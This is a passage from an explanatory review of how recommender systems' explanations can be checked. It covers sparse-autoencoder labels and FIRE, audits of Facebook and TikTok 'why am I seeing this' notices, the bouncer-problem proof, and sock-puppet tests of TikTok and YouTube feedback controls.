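| Remainder | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Baking contributes most to the bread recipe's score, but it contributes slightly more to the cake's. Bread would still score higher than cake without the baking feature (0.25 to 0.18), but not without the short videos feature (0.40 to 0.45). The caption "because you like baking" would correctly name a feature that the recommender used, but it would omit short videos, the feature that put bread ahead. If the scores were closer, the remainder, which has no label, could decide the order.

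A label also doesn't identify which of the user's actions activated the feature. In an example from RecSAE's instructions to the language model, a shopper had bought oatmeal, freeze-dried fruit and a variety pack of snack bars. The recommender suggested strawberry snack bars, and one feature's activation was 10 for that suggestion and 0 for the earlier purchases. "Strawberry snack bars" would be a fair label, but it describes what the recommender suggests when the feature is active. To find out which purchase mattered, an engineer would have to delete the purchases one at a time and check how the feature's activation changes. Like an attribution, a label gives no information about the ranking weights.

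The British newspaper *The Telegraph* uses a sparse autoencoder to group its articles by topic, according to its award entry, *Segment-Aware Analytics* (2026), published by the news industry association INMA. A language model turns the full text of each article into an embedding, an autoencoder called CompresSAE groups articles on the same topic, and a language model names the groups. Analysts compare readership, clicks and conversions by topic on dashboards that update every 15 minutes. *The Future is Sparse* (2025) introduced CompresSAE as a way to save memory when retrieving items. Because the newspaper's groups are based on the articles' text, they describe what the articles are about and cannot explain why a recommender sent one to a particular reader. The entry describes the labels as clear but does not report how accurate they are.

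### Explanations that imitate reviews

Many researchers have instead trained models to write explanations, usually with customer reviews as examples, because reviews are plentiful and each one links a user to an item. Training rewards the model for producing words like the user's. But a guest who reviews a hotel describes her stay and doesn't know why a recommender would have picked the hotel. A model could therefore learn to predict her review word for word without learning anything about the recommender.

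*FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this practice for confusing a user's opinion with the system's reasoning. The researchers ran six earlier systems on the same data. When a hotel guest had praised the selection of hot and cold dishes, four of the systems wrote that the room was clean or a good size. Only 5% of the hotel explanations from one of these, ERRA, were distinct, compared with 98% of real reviews. The usual measures of quality can miss such faults. BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, gave 0 to a good paraphrase of a sentence about a rooftop view. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, gave 0.94 to a scrambled sentence that made no sense.

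FIRE, their alternative, builds explanations from the recommender's own calculation:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the reviews in the training data and lists users' needs and items' features. Clustering software groups similar phrases.
2. For every user and item, FIRE counts how often each group comes up and adds together the ratings that went with it.
3. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, uses these numbers to predict whether the user's opinion will be positive, neutral or negative.
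4. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, identifies the numbers that influenced the prediction most.
5. The language model receives the names of up to five of the groups behind them, along with the predicted opinion, and writes 20 to 30 words linking a need to a feature.

XGBoost predicted opinions about as well as the neural systems. Its F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.73 for hotels, 0.72 for films and 0.65 for restaurants, compared with 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63 for the best earlier results. Using readable inputs therefore made little difference to accuracy in this task, though predicting an opinion about a given hotel is easier than choosing one from a large catalogue.

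The tests of the explanations themselves are less convincing. Sani and colleagues counted how often an explanation named the same need as the user's real review. FIRE's explanations did so for 56% of hotels, 57% of films and 50% of restaurants. The figures for PRAG, which retrieves sentences from old reviews, were 46%, 48% and 50%, and it was slightly better than FIRE at naming the right features of restaurants. A match with the review shows that the explanation anticipated the user's opinion, but the paper set out to replace this standard. FIRE's explanations also had the right tone for the predicted opinion, which is expected because the language model's instructions included the prediction. Eighteen people rated only how well the language model extracted phrases and scored explanations. Sani and colleagues did not test whether removing the named factors changed the prediction.

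FIRE's explanations are still more likely to be faithful than those of systems that imitate reviews, because FIRE starts from an attribution computed on the model that made the prediction. The last step can introduce errors, because the instructions, as Sani and colleagues describe them, name the influential factors without indicating whether each counted for or against the prediction. Cleanliness might be influential because a user hardly ever mentions it, yet the explanation could still describe her as caring about it. The required link between needs and features is also a problem. "It has a gym, and exercise is important to you" implies that the two factors worked together, but their separate SHAP scores don't show that. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that some of FIRE's explanations join needs and features that have no sensible connection.

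The word "faithfulness" can refer to something else in this literature. *MATRAG* (Mehta, 2026) describes a system that scores a film by adding a prediction from collaborative filtering, a match with the film's content and a language model's prediction. Its faithfulness measure checks whether each claim in an explanation follows from retrieved facts and from the system's written reasoning. If a film came first purely because similar users watched it, an explanation that correctly named its director could still get a perfect score.

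### Reasoning written before the recommendation

A language model that writes its reasons before choosing an item avoids one weakness of these captions, because the reasons can affect the choice. *OneRec-Think* (2025) applies this to generative recommenders such as Kuaishou's OneRec. The model first writes a rationale about the user's preferences, then generates the item's code in the same pass. But the model also takes the user's history as input, so it could generate the same code regardless of the rationale.

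A tester could check whether a model's stated reason affects its recommendation by editing the reason. Suppose the model writes that a user likes baking and then recommends a bread recipe. The tester could change "baking" to "football", leave the user's history unchanged, and let the model continue. If it still recommends the bread, that part of the text did not affect the choice. The tester should also try rewordings that keep the meaning, because a model that responds to any change in wording may not be responding to the reason.

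Some published comparisons are relevant to such a test. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) says that Kuaishou's earlier OneRec models recommended no better when they wrote out their reasoning than when they did not, though the two modes may have recommended different items of equal quality. It also reports that training on examples with written reasoning improved recommendations in several areas even when the model then wrote out no reasoning. Some of the benefit must therefore lie in the model's parameters, where a user cannot read it. The new model, OneReason-8B, shows what the report calls a "promising" advantage when it reasons in text. If that advantage holds up, the text influences the recommendations more than it did in the earlier models.

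*Learning to Reason with Predictive Gains for Generative Recommendation* (2026) tests whether pieces of reasoning help a model predict the item that the user chose next. In one example, OneRec-Think's text misidentified items in the user's history and treated the item to be predicted as something she had already chosen. These errors made the prediction worse, so the text affected the result. The paper also found that correct statements about a user's preferences did not always help. A user could confirm such a statement from her own history even though it had contributed nothing to a good recommendation. However, the paper measures how reasoning affects the prediction of the item the user chose, and a test of faithfulness would have to measure its effect on the item the model recommended. None of these findings shows how often a changed rationale would lead to a different recommendation.

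These systems may stop writing out their reasoning. OneRec-Think contrasts its approach with implicit reasoning, in which a model does extra computation without producing text. *Implicit Reasoning for Large Language Model-based Generative Recommendation* (2026) pursues that alternative. An engineer who wanted to follow such a model's reasoning would have to read its activations instead.

### What engineers use

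Engineers at news organizations could try many of these methods today, since they have access to their own models. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues interviewed 15 people at nine such organizations for *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026): the BBC, the Dutch broadcaster NOS, the *Los Angeles Times*, *Der Spiegel*, JP/Politiken, DPG Media, Schibsted, Ground News and Cafeyn. Six worked in engineering, four in data science and five in product teams. Seven of the organizations personalized some of their news.

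None of the organizations reported using explainability algorithms for any purpose. One product manager thought that engineers on the team "probably use everything" when debugging, including attribution methods, but Kareem and colleagues could not establish what the engineers used. Interviewees described mostly manual debugging. They picked a few users and checked those users' recommendations, or looked at what the most similar users had read. One team rescaled all its scores to run from 0 to 1 so that colleagues could tell when a score was high. Another engineer had tried a chatbot for debugging but lost more time to its mistakes than it saved.

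Three organizations had internal dashboards, which helped engineers talk to editors. At one, editors had objected when the recommender linked a report about arson attacks at a synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. The pairing was a plausible result of comparing texts, but people could see it was inappropriate without examining an embedding. Editors' rules about such cases also help determine many recommendations, and these rules can be hard to trace. At one organization, for example, different teams had written similar rules for removing political programmes in different ways.

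Interviewees disagreed about whether readers want explanations. One engineer said that only one person, a student, had asked about the recommender in its first year. Others worried about overloading readers or prompting complaints. Four were open to offering explanations but cited other priorities, poor data infrastructure or lack of time. The small number of questions is weak evidence that readers are indifferent, since people rarely ask about a system they have not noticed.

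Kareem and colleagues recommend that newsrooms start with explanations for their own staff, debug more systematically, and record when a business rule changes a recommendation. They found interviewees through research contacts and referrals, which would tend to favour people interested in research, so explainability tools may be at least as rare in other newsrooms. The large social media platforms have far bigger engineering teams than most of these organizations, and the interviews provide no evidence about what those teams use.

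## Are the reasons that platforms show users true, and can users tell?

Facebook has attached a "Why am I seeing this ad?" notice to its ads since 2014, and TikTok later added a "Why this video?" notice to its feed. Outsiders can't compare these notices with the calculations behind them, but researchers can check a notice if they already know part of the true answer because they bought the ad or control the account that received the video.

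### Reasons for showing an ad

An advertiser on Facebook describes an audience by its attributes, such as an interest in both koalas and kangaroos. Facebook infers who has those attributes and uses auctions to match ads with people. Even a full list of the advertiser's choices would therefore leave out Facebook's part in the decision.

For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues used a browser extension to collect 26,000 ads and their explanations from 35 Facebook users over five months. They also completed 96 experiments in which they bought ads, aimed them at users and compared each explanation with the audience they had specified. They called an explanation complete if it listed every attribute the advertiser had used. It was incorrect if a reason it gave was an attribute the advertiser had not used, and misleading if it gave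 such an attribute as a possible reason.

Facebook's explanations were incomplete. When the researchers targeted people interested in both instant messaging and mobile phones, the notice mentioned only instant messaging. Facebook seemed to prefer showing demographic attributes over interests, and interests over behaviour. It also seemed to pick the most common attribute, though Quartz's *Why am I seeing this ad explanations on Facebook are incomplete* cautions that the study did not conclusively prove this. If the advertiser had used information from a data broker, a company that sells personal data, the notice named the broker but not the information, so a user couldn't tell whether the advertiser had chosen her for her income or her type of home.

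Some explanations were also misleading. When the researchers bought ads without specifying a location, Facebook always listed location as a possible reason for seeing them. The 35 volunteers can't represent all Facebook users, but the ad experiments didn't need a representative sample because the researchers knew what targeting they had chosen.

If a platform prefers to give common attributes as the reasons for an ad, an advertiser can more easily hide a sensitive one. The Conversation's *Facebook’s transparency efforts hide key reasons for showing ads* gives the example of an advertiser who wants to reach people with incomes below $20,000 a year and could add the condition that they must also have used a mobile phone. Nearly everyone has, so the audience hardly changes, but Facebook becomes more likely to mention phone use. That reason would be true, since someone who had never used a mobile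 phone would not have been shown the ad. But it would be nearly useless to the user who sees it, because it also applies to almost everyone who was not shown the ad.

Facebook later stopped offering advertisers information from data brokers, according to Quartz. In *Understand Why You're Seeing Certain Ads* (Thulasi, 2019), Facebook acknowledged that the notice had highlighted only one or two reasons and promised to show users more.

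By the time of the next study, advertisers no longer had to choose attributes. The Advantage+ tool from Meta, Facebook's parent company, finds an audience for them using people's past purchases, their browsing and the behaviour of similar users. In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected 3,868 ads from 201 people and identified those for things available only in one area, such as local events or houses for sale. For 67% of these local ads, the notice listed only generic facts, such as being over 18 and living in the United States. Another 17% of the notices mentioned an interest, and 16% mentioned the person's activity.

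Castleman and Korolova conclude that most of these explanations were not faithful. However, they couldn't see which ads had used Advantage+, and an advertiser who used it may have asked only for adults in the United States. The notice would then have accurately listed the advertiser's choices, but those choices would have explained almost nothing, because Meta's software had selected the audience. Facebook's explanations could therefore have become less informative without becoming less accurate. In 2023 Meta added a section on the user's own activity. Machine learning models similar to the ones that deliver the ads generate this section, so its accuracy depends on how closely the two sets of models agree.

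### Reasons for showing a video

When TikTok launched its notice, Popular Science's *TikTok to tell users the ‘why’ behind ‘For You’* described it as a hint that would reveal no major details about the algorithm. Users find it by tapping the share icon and then a question mark.

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024, *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*) collected TikTok's explanations for its recommendations using automated test accounts, so they knew everything each account had done. Some accounts did not engage with videos, while others liked or shared them or followed other users. The explanations always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". Many of the personal reasons could not have been true. For example, one account had never posted a comment, but TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the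 videos it recommended to that account.

This is more serious than the faults in Facebook's notices, because the stated reason is false, not just incomplete. But it looks more like carelessness than concealment, since TikTok had nothing obvious to gain from inventing comments and the account's owner could easily have noticed the error. The finding also does not show why TikTok recommended those videos.

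A later study raises a doubt about tests of this kind. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran test accounts in January and February 2025, then used European data protection law to request TikTok's records on them. The records suggested that TikTok's recommender had ignored some of the accounts' likes and follows. If the same happened in the earlier study, a notice that left out a like may have been correct. But a missing record can't explain why TikTok mentioned comments that nobody wrote, so this doubt doesn't affect the 34% figure.

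The 34% figure describes TikTok at the time of the study, published in May 2024, and may be out of date. Mosnar and colleagues found that the results of TikTok audits often hold only for a short time, but they did not retest the explanations.

### Lists of inferred interests

A platform can also show a user what it has inferred about her in general. Facebook has long had an ad preferences page that lists a user's supposed interests. *Facebook's Advertising Platform* (2018) criticized the page because it omitted some inferences that advertisers could use, such as a person's income range and the value of her home. To opt out, a user had to remove her interests one at a time, and an active user could have hundreds.

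Instagram introduced a similar display, "Your Algorithm", in December 2025. It lists the topics that the app infers a user likes in Reels, its short videos, and lets the user add or remove topics. The list could accurately record Instagram's inferences and still poorly explain why a particular video appeared, because any given topic may not have affected that choice. A researcher could test whether a topic affects recommendations by removing it from some accounts' lists, leaving it on others, and counting how many videos about it each group receives.

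Castleman and Korolova ran a test like this on Facebook's ad topics. They asked a random half of their participants to mark "See less" for either parenting or weight control. The first and last rounds of the study were about two weeks apart, and an ad only partly about the topic counted as half an ad.

| Average share of ads about the topic | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, marked "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
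| Parenting, not marked | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Weight control, marked "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Weight control, not marked | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Ads about weight control increased in both groups, perhaps because the researchers had asked participants who saw no such ads to visit the websites of companies such as WeightWatchers. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective. It clearly did not stop the ads, but their conclusion seems slightly too strong. For both topics, people who used the control did better than people who didn't, and with at most 22 ads from each person, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

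Castleman and Korolova suspect that the "See less" control suits an older system, in which advertisers picked interests from a list. The control stops advertisers from using a chosen interest to target a user. Software that finds an audience from people's behaviour doesn't need that interest, so it can keep choosing the same people. Instagram's topics could have the same weakness if they only summarize what its model has learned.

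### The bouncer problem

These audits worked because the researchers knew what they had bought or what their accounts had done. An ordinary user has only her own experience and the reason the platform gives her. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that these are never enough to detect a well-constructed false reason.

They compare the platform to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of the colour of their skin. He can't say this, so he uses something else about each person as an excuse. He might tell one man that the club doesn't allow white shoes. The man is wearing white shoes and has been turned away, so everything he can check fits the explanation, but he can't check whether the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes.

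Formally, a provider has a model *C* that outputs yes or no for each person *x*. The provider is willing to mention some facts about the person but doesn't want to admit using the others, called hidden features. The law may forbid their use, or the provider may want to keep them from competitors. The model is legitimate if changing a person's hidden features never changes its output.

Le Merrer and Trédan then make the provider's task deliberately hard. It must always give an explanation, the explanation must be true of the person, and it must fit the decision. If a provider can lie under these conditions, lying is only easier when explanations can be vague or incomplete. The provider proceeds as follows:

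1. It uses the real model, hidden features included, to reach a decision *y* about *x*.
2. It builds a substitute model, *C′*, that ignores the hidden features and also gives *y* for *x*.
3. It gives the person the decision *y* with an explanation of *C′*.

A substitute always exists. The simplest one gives *y* to anyone who shares this person's visible features and the opposite answer to everyone else. Its explanation would amount to "because it's you", which few people would accept, but the provider has many others to choose from. Every rule that uses only visible features can be paired with the rule that gives the opposite answers, and exactly one rule in each pair gives *y* for this person. Half of all the possible legitimate rules would therefore serve as substitutes.

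For some models, the provider can automatically produce a convincing substitute for the true explanation. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of questions. The provider can keep only the branch that the user followed and delete every question about a feature it wants to hide. In the paper's example, a bouncer admits a disguised guest aged 49 but refuses a disguised guest aged 62. After deleting the question about age, the bouncer can give the disguise as the only reason for refusing the older guest.

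A user can't detect the lie from one explanation, because an honest provider whose real model is *C′* would give this person the same decision and the same explanation as the dishonest provider. Any test based only on that decision and explanation would give the same result for both providers, so it would be wrong about one of them.

### Comparing two people

Suppose an app shows a betting video to football fans who use it after midnight, and the company wants to hide that the app takes the time of day into account. Ana and Ben both ask about the video.

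| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Follows football | Yes | Yes |
| Follows boxing | No | No |
| Uses the app after midnight | Yes | No |
| Receives the betting video | Yes | No |
| Substitute rule | Show it to football fans | Show it to boxing fans |
| Reason given | "You follow football" | "You don't follow boxing" |

Suppose a platform tells Ana that she was shown a video because she follows football, and tells Ben that he wasn't shown it because he doesn't follow boxing. Each reason is true of the person who receives it and fits the decision. But if Ana and Ben compare which sports they follow, they will find that both follow football and neither follows boxing, so no rule based only on those two facts could have shown the video to Ana and not to Ben.

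Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they have the same visible features but receive different decisions. A legitimate model can't produce an incoherent pair, because its decisions depend only on visible features. A model that uses hidden features always produces at least one. By definition, there must be some person whose decision changes when only her hidden features change, and her profiles before and after the change form the pair.

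Two queries are therefore enough to catch a provider giving false reasons, if the tester chooses the right two. To be certain that a provider is hiding nothing, she would have to search every possible profile, and just 20 yes-or-no features produce more than a million profiles.

To estimate how hard a pair would be to find in practice, Le Merrer and Trédan used public data on 1,000 bank customers in Germany. They trained 30 neural networks to judge whether a customer was a good credit risk. Of the 24 features, they treated as hidden the customer's employment, age, whether they were a foreigner, and a combined entry for sex and personal status. They then took 50 customers, replaced each one's hidden features with those of each of the other 49 in turn, and counted how often the decision changed.

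Swapping all four hidden features changed 4.25% of decisions on average. The entry for sex and personal status changed only 0.27% by itself, and being a foreigner changed 2.27%. The paper puts the number of pairs needed for 99% confidence at 160. The usual formula gives a smaller number:

ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0425) ≈ 106

A tester who checked about that many pairs would have only a 1% chance of missing every incoherent one. The same formula gives the paper's figure of 160 pairs for 99.9% confidence.

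Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an isolated user could hardly detect the lie. That seems right, but a hundred pairs would not be many for a research team with automated accounts. The networks in this test also relied only slightly on the hidden features, because nobody had designed them to discriminate.

Heavier discrimination is easier to find. Suppose a bank accepts a share *p* of one group and a smaller share, *α* × *p*, of another. If everyone it accepts from the second group would also have been accepted as a member of the first, the chance that a matched pair is incoherent is

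*p* × (1 − *α*)

An *α* below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, taken from guidance by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. When *p* is 0.5 and *α* is 0.8, a tenth of the pairs are incoherent, and a tester needs about 44 pairs for 99% confidence. If *α* is 0.1 and *p* is still 0.5, she needs about eight.

These calculations assume that the tester can create whatever profiles she likes and knows which features the provider might be hiding. But a platform can limit queries or block accounts that behave oddly, and it may use features no outsider has thought of. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a count of up to 893 features for ad placement on Facebook. They suggest that users could pool their observations, as researchers did when they used 43 Uber accounts to study surge pricing, or that cryptographic protocols could be developed to verify explanations.

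### Why the test is weaker for recommenders

A bouncer must either admit or refuse each person, but Le Merrer and Trédan point out that recommending one item doesn't rule out recommending another. If Ana receives the betting video and Ben receives match highlights, the company can say without contradicting itself that both videos suit football fans and that Ben may get the betting video tomorrow.

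A tester could ask a narrower question, such as which of two particular videos came first. She would still need two accounts with histories that are identical except for the hidden feature, and the system would have to choose from the same candidates for both. She would also have to repeat the comparison, because feeds vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the user. Real users almost never match this closely, so she would probably have to use test accounts.

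Platforms' explanations are also weaker than the theory assumes. In the theory, an explanation works like a rule, so if white shoes are the reason, everyone in white shoes stays outside. "Because you follow cooking accounts" isn't a rule like that, since many people follow cooking accounts and never see this bread recipe. Facebook's older notices, which began with "One reason you are seeing this ad", were weaker still. An incoherent pair could prove that a platform uses something it hasn't mentioned, but not that such a notice was false.

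Le Merrer and Trédan show only that a provider could lie in this way. Facebook's notices left out sensitive reasons more simply, by giving another true reason instead. TikTok's impossible comments are evidence that it wasn't using this trick, because a provider using it would pick something that was true of the user.

### What users notice and like

A user who never comments could spot TikTok's error, but one who comments every day would probably believe the notice. *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025), an interview study of Facebook users, suggests that people care most about explanations when a recommendation is unfamiliar or doesn't match their expectations. If so, users are unlikely to give much attention to a false reason for an unsurprising post. The participants wanted short explanations without technical language that included the purpose of the content. They already had their own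 theories, and one believed that most mobile apps sell their users' data to Facebook.

Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the "Why"*, asked 120 people to rate explanations in the styles of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. People generally found them satisfactory, but many doubted that the platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. The audits suggest this doubt was justified. Participants who knew more about algorithms rated the explanations higher, and their knowledge mattered more than which platform's style they saw. They may have understood the explanations better or just found the vocabulary familiar. The experiment compared platforms and styles but didn't vary whether the explanations were faithful, so it can't show whether knowledgeable users are better at recognizing false ones.

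Older experiments had already shown that an explanation people like may not help them judge the item. In Herlocker and colleagues' comparison, participants rated how likely they would be to see a film after viewing each display, so the simple displays that did best were the most persuasive. In 2005 Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney tested one of these displays, a chart of similar users' ratings, with books. People who saw only the chart rated books higher than they did after learning more about them. They judged books more accurately when the explanation listed words from the book's description or showed which of their own earlier ratings had influenced the recommendation.

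A chart of similar users' ratings is faithful if those ratings did produce the recommendation, but people may still expect too much of the book. A platform that wants to help its users choose well would therefore have to test whether they expect too much, as well as whether its explanations are faithful.

Later research is less helpful than its volume suggests. A 2025 review by Wardatzky and colleagues of 124 papers with user studies of recommender explanations found that participants often did not represent the people who use such systems. *Assessing the Quality of Data-Based Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Petraitytė and Slotkienė, 2026) examined 13 papers published since 2021. Nine reported precision and recall, which usually measure how accurate a system's predictions are. Only two measured trust, two measured effectiveness, and one measured how closely the explanations matched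 the model. The exact counts don't mean much, because they come from a student conference paper with a small sample that includes systems for diagnosing skin cancer and choosing crops.

An experiment could test directly whether users can tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. Researchers would show some people a caption naming a factor that had changed their recommendations, and others an equally polished caption naming a factor that had made no difference. Both groups would then try to get rid of an unwanted kind of video by acting on their captions. People with the false caption would fail, and could infer that it was false. They might not, though, since even controls with random effects have left people more satisfied with a feed.

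## What can outsiders infer from test accounts and donated data?

Researchers can study more than one user's feed by opening many accounts, making them behave differently and comparing what each receives, or by asking real users for copies of their records. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), most platform audits rely on such outputs and give limited insight into the mechanisms behind them. Some audits have still tried to find out what a recommender responds to, as well as what it shows.

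### Kinds of audit

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed a classification of audit designs that later reviews build on. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) lists the five designs as code audits, noninvasive user audits, scraping audits, sock puppet audits and crowdsourced audits. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, uses a list that leaves out the noninvasive user audit and includes the "carrier puppet", a fake user whose actions affect the real system and may reach real people.

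| Design | What researchers do | What they can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the code that makes up the algorithm | Nothing, unless they can run it |
| Noninvasive user audit | Study people's ordinary use of the platform | Nothing |
| Scraping | Send repeated queries and save the results | The query |
| Test accounts (sock puppets) | Write programs that pose as users | An account's profile and behaviour |
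| Carrier puppets | Do the same, with actions that reach other users | Also what those users receive |
| Crowdsourcing | Recruit people as testers | The testers' tasks |

Data donation is closest to the noninvasive user audit, since donors have already used the platform in their own way. *WEIRD Audits?* (2024), a review by Urman and colleagues, counted 87 papers that scraped without personalization, 48 that scraped with it, 32 that used crowdsourcing and one that audited code. Scraping without a personal history can show what a platform promotes in general, but not how it uses anyone's past behaviour.

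### One difference between two accounts

Suppose a researcher opens a TikTok account, likes every cookery video, and sees the feed fill with cookery. The cause may be the likes, the time the account spent watching those videos, or a cookery craze that week. To isolate the effect of the likes, she needs a control account, opened at the same time and place, that follows the same rules for watching videos but likes none. The two accounts will soon receive different videos, so she can't match everything they see.

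Mosnar and colleagues ran pairs like this in early 2025. Each account went through up to 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. The test account liked some videos, followed some creators, watched some videos for longer or appeared to be in another country, while its control did not. In one pair, both accounts behaved identically, to measure how much feeds differ by chance.

The feeds of identical accounts differed a great deal. To compare two videos, the researchers divided the number of hashtags they shared by the number of distinct hashtags across both, so two shared hashtags out of ten gave 20%. They then averaged this over all pairs of videos from the two feeds. The identical accounts scored only 10%. Among control accounts with the same settings, scores ranged from 2% to 28%, so a score of 5% between a test account and its control would be no evidence that the test account's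 behaviour had affected its feed.

### What TikTok responds to

Studies of TikTok disagree about which user behaviour affects the feed most. Boeker and Urman used test accounts in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) and found that following a creator had the largest effect, watching certain videos for longer the second largest, and liking certain videos the third.

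Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues used donated data in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024). European data protection law entitles people to a copy of their records, and 347 TikTok users had given theirs to researchers for an earlier study. The team examined 1,000 videos from each of the 220 users who had received at least that many. They labelled a video as personalized if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos the user had liked, or having the same creator as one they had watched to the end.

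A little over half the videos met a condition, compared with 20% when the researchers shuffled videos between users. They concluded that TikTok drew on users' interests for 30% to 50% of its recommendations. If every personalized video met a condition, and 20% of the rest did so by chance, an observed 50% would mean that 37.5% were personalized, which is within that range.

However, the conditions detect whether a recommended video resembles one the user liked, not why it was recommended. A user who likes a football video and then receives another may be getting it because the platform was recommending football to everyone in her country during the World Cup. The shuffle mixed users who may have watched at different times, so it would not fully control for such trends.

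Vombatkere and colleagues also compared users with the most and least personalized feeds. The first group had liked 14% of their videos, against 3% for the second, and got 30% of their videos from creators they followed, against 2%. They had watched 93% of the average video's length, against 84%. The researchers concluded that likes and follows were the main drivers of personalization. But likes and follows also helped define which videos counted as personalized, so someone who likes many videos gives later ones more chances to count as personalized, even in a random feed.

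By 2025 the ranking seemed to have changed. Mosnar and colleagues concluded that watching was the strongest factor, ahead of following. One of their measures was the average number of views that a feed's videos had received, which should fall as a recommender moves from popular videos to niche ones. They compared the first 125 videos with the last 125:

| What the test accounts did | Fall in average views, control accounts | Fall in average views, test accounts |
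|---|---|---|
| Liked or followed at random | 18% | 67% |
| Liked chosen topics or creators | 66% | 64% |
| Watched random videos for longer | 38% | 2% |
| Watched chosen topics for longer | 64% | 70% |

Chance, or a change in what was popular, could account for most of the apparent effect of random likes and follows in the top row. The control accounts in the top two rows had the same instructions, which were to watch each video to the end, or for two minutes if it was longer, and to like nothing. Yet the results of these two control groups differed by 48 percentage points, almost as much as the 49 points between the test accounts in the top row and their controls.

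Hashtags offer some evidence that watch time affects recommendations. Over the course of the test, accounts that watched some videos for longer became one or two percentage points less similar to their controls in hashtags, while accounts that liked or followed did not. This evidence is weak because most of the tests ran only once, although repeats of a few gave no significantly different results. Better evidence is that accounts that played videos on chosen topics four times then received clearly more videos on those topics, though playing them twice made little difference.

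Location had a clearer effect. On a looser measure, which counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag, control accounts in the United States were 80% to 90% similar to one another, but only about 65% similar to most of the accounts that appeared to be abroad. Language probably explains part of that gap.

### Do YouTube's feedback buttons work?

YouTube's feedback buttons are a good way to test how a recommender responds to users, because people press them to change what they see. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested four of them in a randomized experiment described in *Meager and inadequate* (2022). Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined which of four signals the button sent to YouTube. In the placebo group, the button sent nothing.

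According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 22,722 people took part between December 2021 and June 2022, and 6,147 of them rejected at least one video. Research assistants judged the similarity of 44,434 pairs, each a rejected video and a later recommendation, and a machine learning model estimated it for the rest. In the placebo group, the recommendation was too similar to the rejected video in about 2.3% of the pairs. The headline results in Mozilla's *Does this button work?* come from the pairs that the research assistants judged.

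*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) tested the same buttons with 139 test accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion, the political left or the political right. It then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic, using a single method. Accounts that tested different methods had watched the same videos, and a control group only refreshed the homepage.

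| Button | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for new recommendations |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The experiments on "Not interested" got different results, but they also tested the button differently. Mozilla's participants rejected about five videos each on average and otherwise watched whatever they liked, which may have included similar videos. The test accounts pressed the button whenever the topic appeared and watched nothing else. Mozilla also counted recommendations beside a video that was playing, where buttons had less effect in its experiment and Liu and colleagues found no significant effect. So the button can work for someone who uses it persistently,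 but most people will get much less from it.

Liu and colleagues also checked which channels the remaining videos came from. After an account used "Don't recommend channel", the channels it had blocked supplied at most 2% of its homepage, but other channels on the same topic supplied 16% to 24%. After an account used "Not interested", the rejected channels disappeared from its homepage, and other channels on the topic supplied only 0% to 10%. YouTube apparently treated "Don't recommend channel" as feedback about the channel and "Not interested" as feedback about something closer to the topic.

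Mozilla also suggested that YouTube was not really interested in what its users wanted, but the experiment measured only how much the buttons did, and they could be weak for several reasons. A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. That could explain why similar videos kept coming from other channels, but not why blocked channels still made up about 0.1% of later recommendations, compared with 0.4% in the placebo group. Some users may have searched for a blocked channel and watched it again, but Mozilla thought this was unlikely to explain every case.

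Many of the people Mozilla surveyed felt that the buttons changed nothing. But Stray and colleagues point out that users may not notice even large effects of a control, so these impressions can't replace an experiment.

### Recognizing a recommender from behaviour alone

Guidotti, Patania and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this?*, propose a method that needs neither test accounts nor a record of what the platform recommended. It uses only what people did and how they are connected. The researcher lists several types of recommender that the platform might be using, trains a model of user behaviour on the assumption that each in turn is the real one, and sees which assumption fits best. The measure of misfit is

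loss = −Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *R*)

where *y* is what happened between a pair of users *x*, and *R* is the assumed recommender. Suppose two events had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 if the platform recommended popular items, but 0.3 and 0.2 if it used collaborative filtering. With natural logarithms, the losses are 1.6 and 2.8, so the first assumption fits better.

Guidotti and colleagues ran their tests as simulations, using records of which academics had written papers together in place of social media data. They trained a model of how authors choose collaborators and generated artificial choices under known recommenders, such as one that showed everyone the most popular papers and one based on collaborative filtering. In most cases the true recommender fitted best. The exception was a comparison model that used information about the future, which no real recommender could have.

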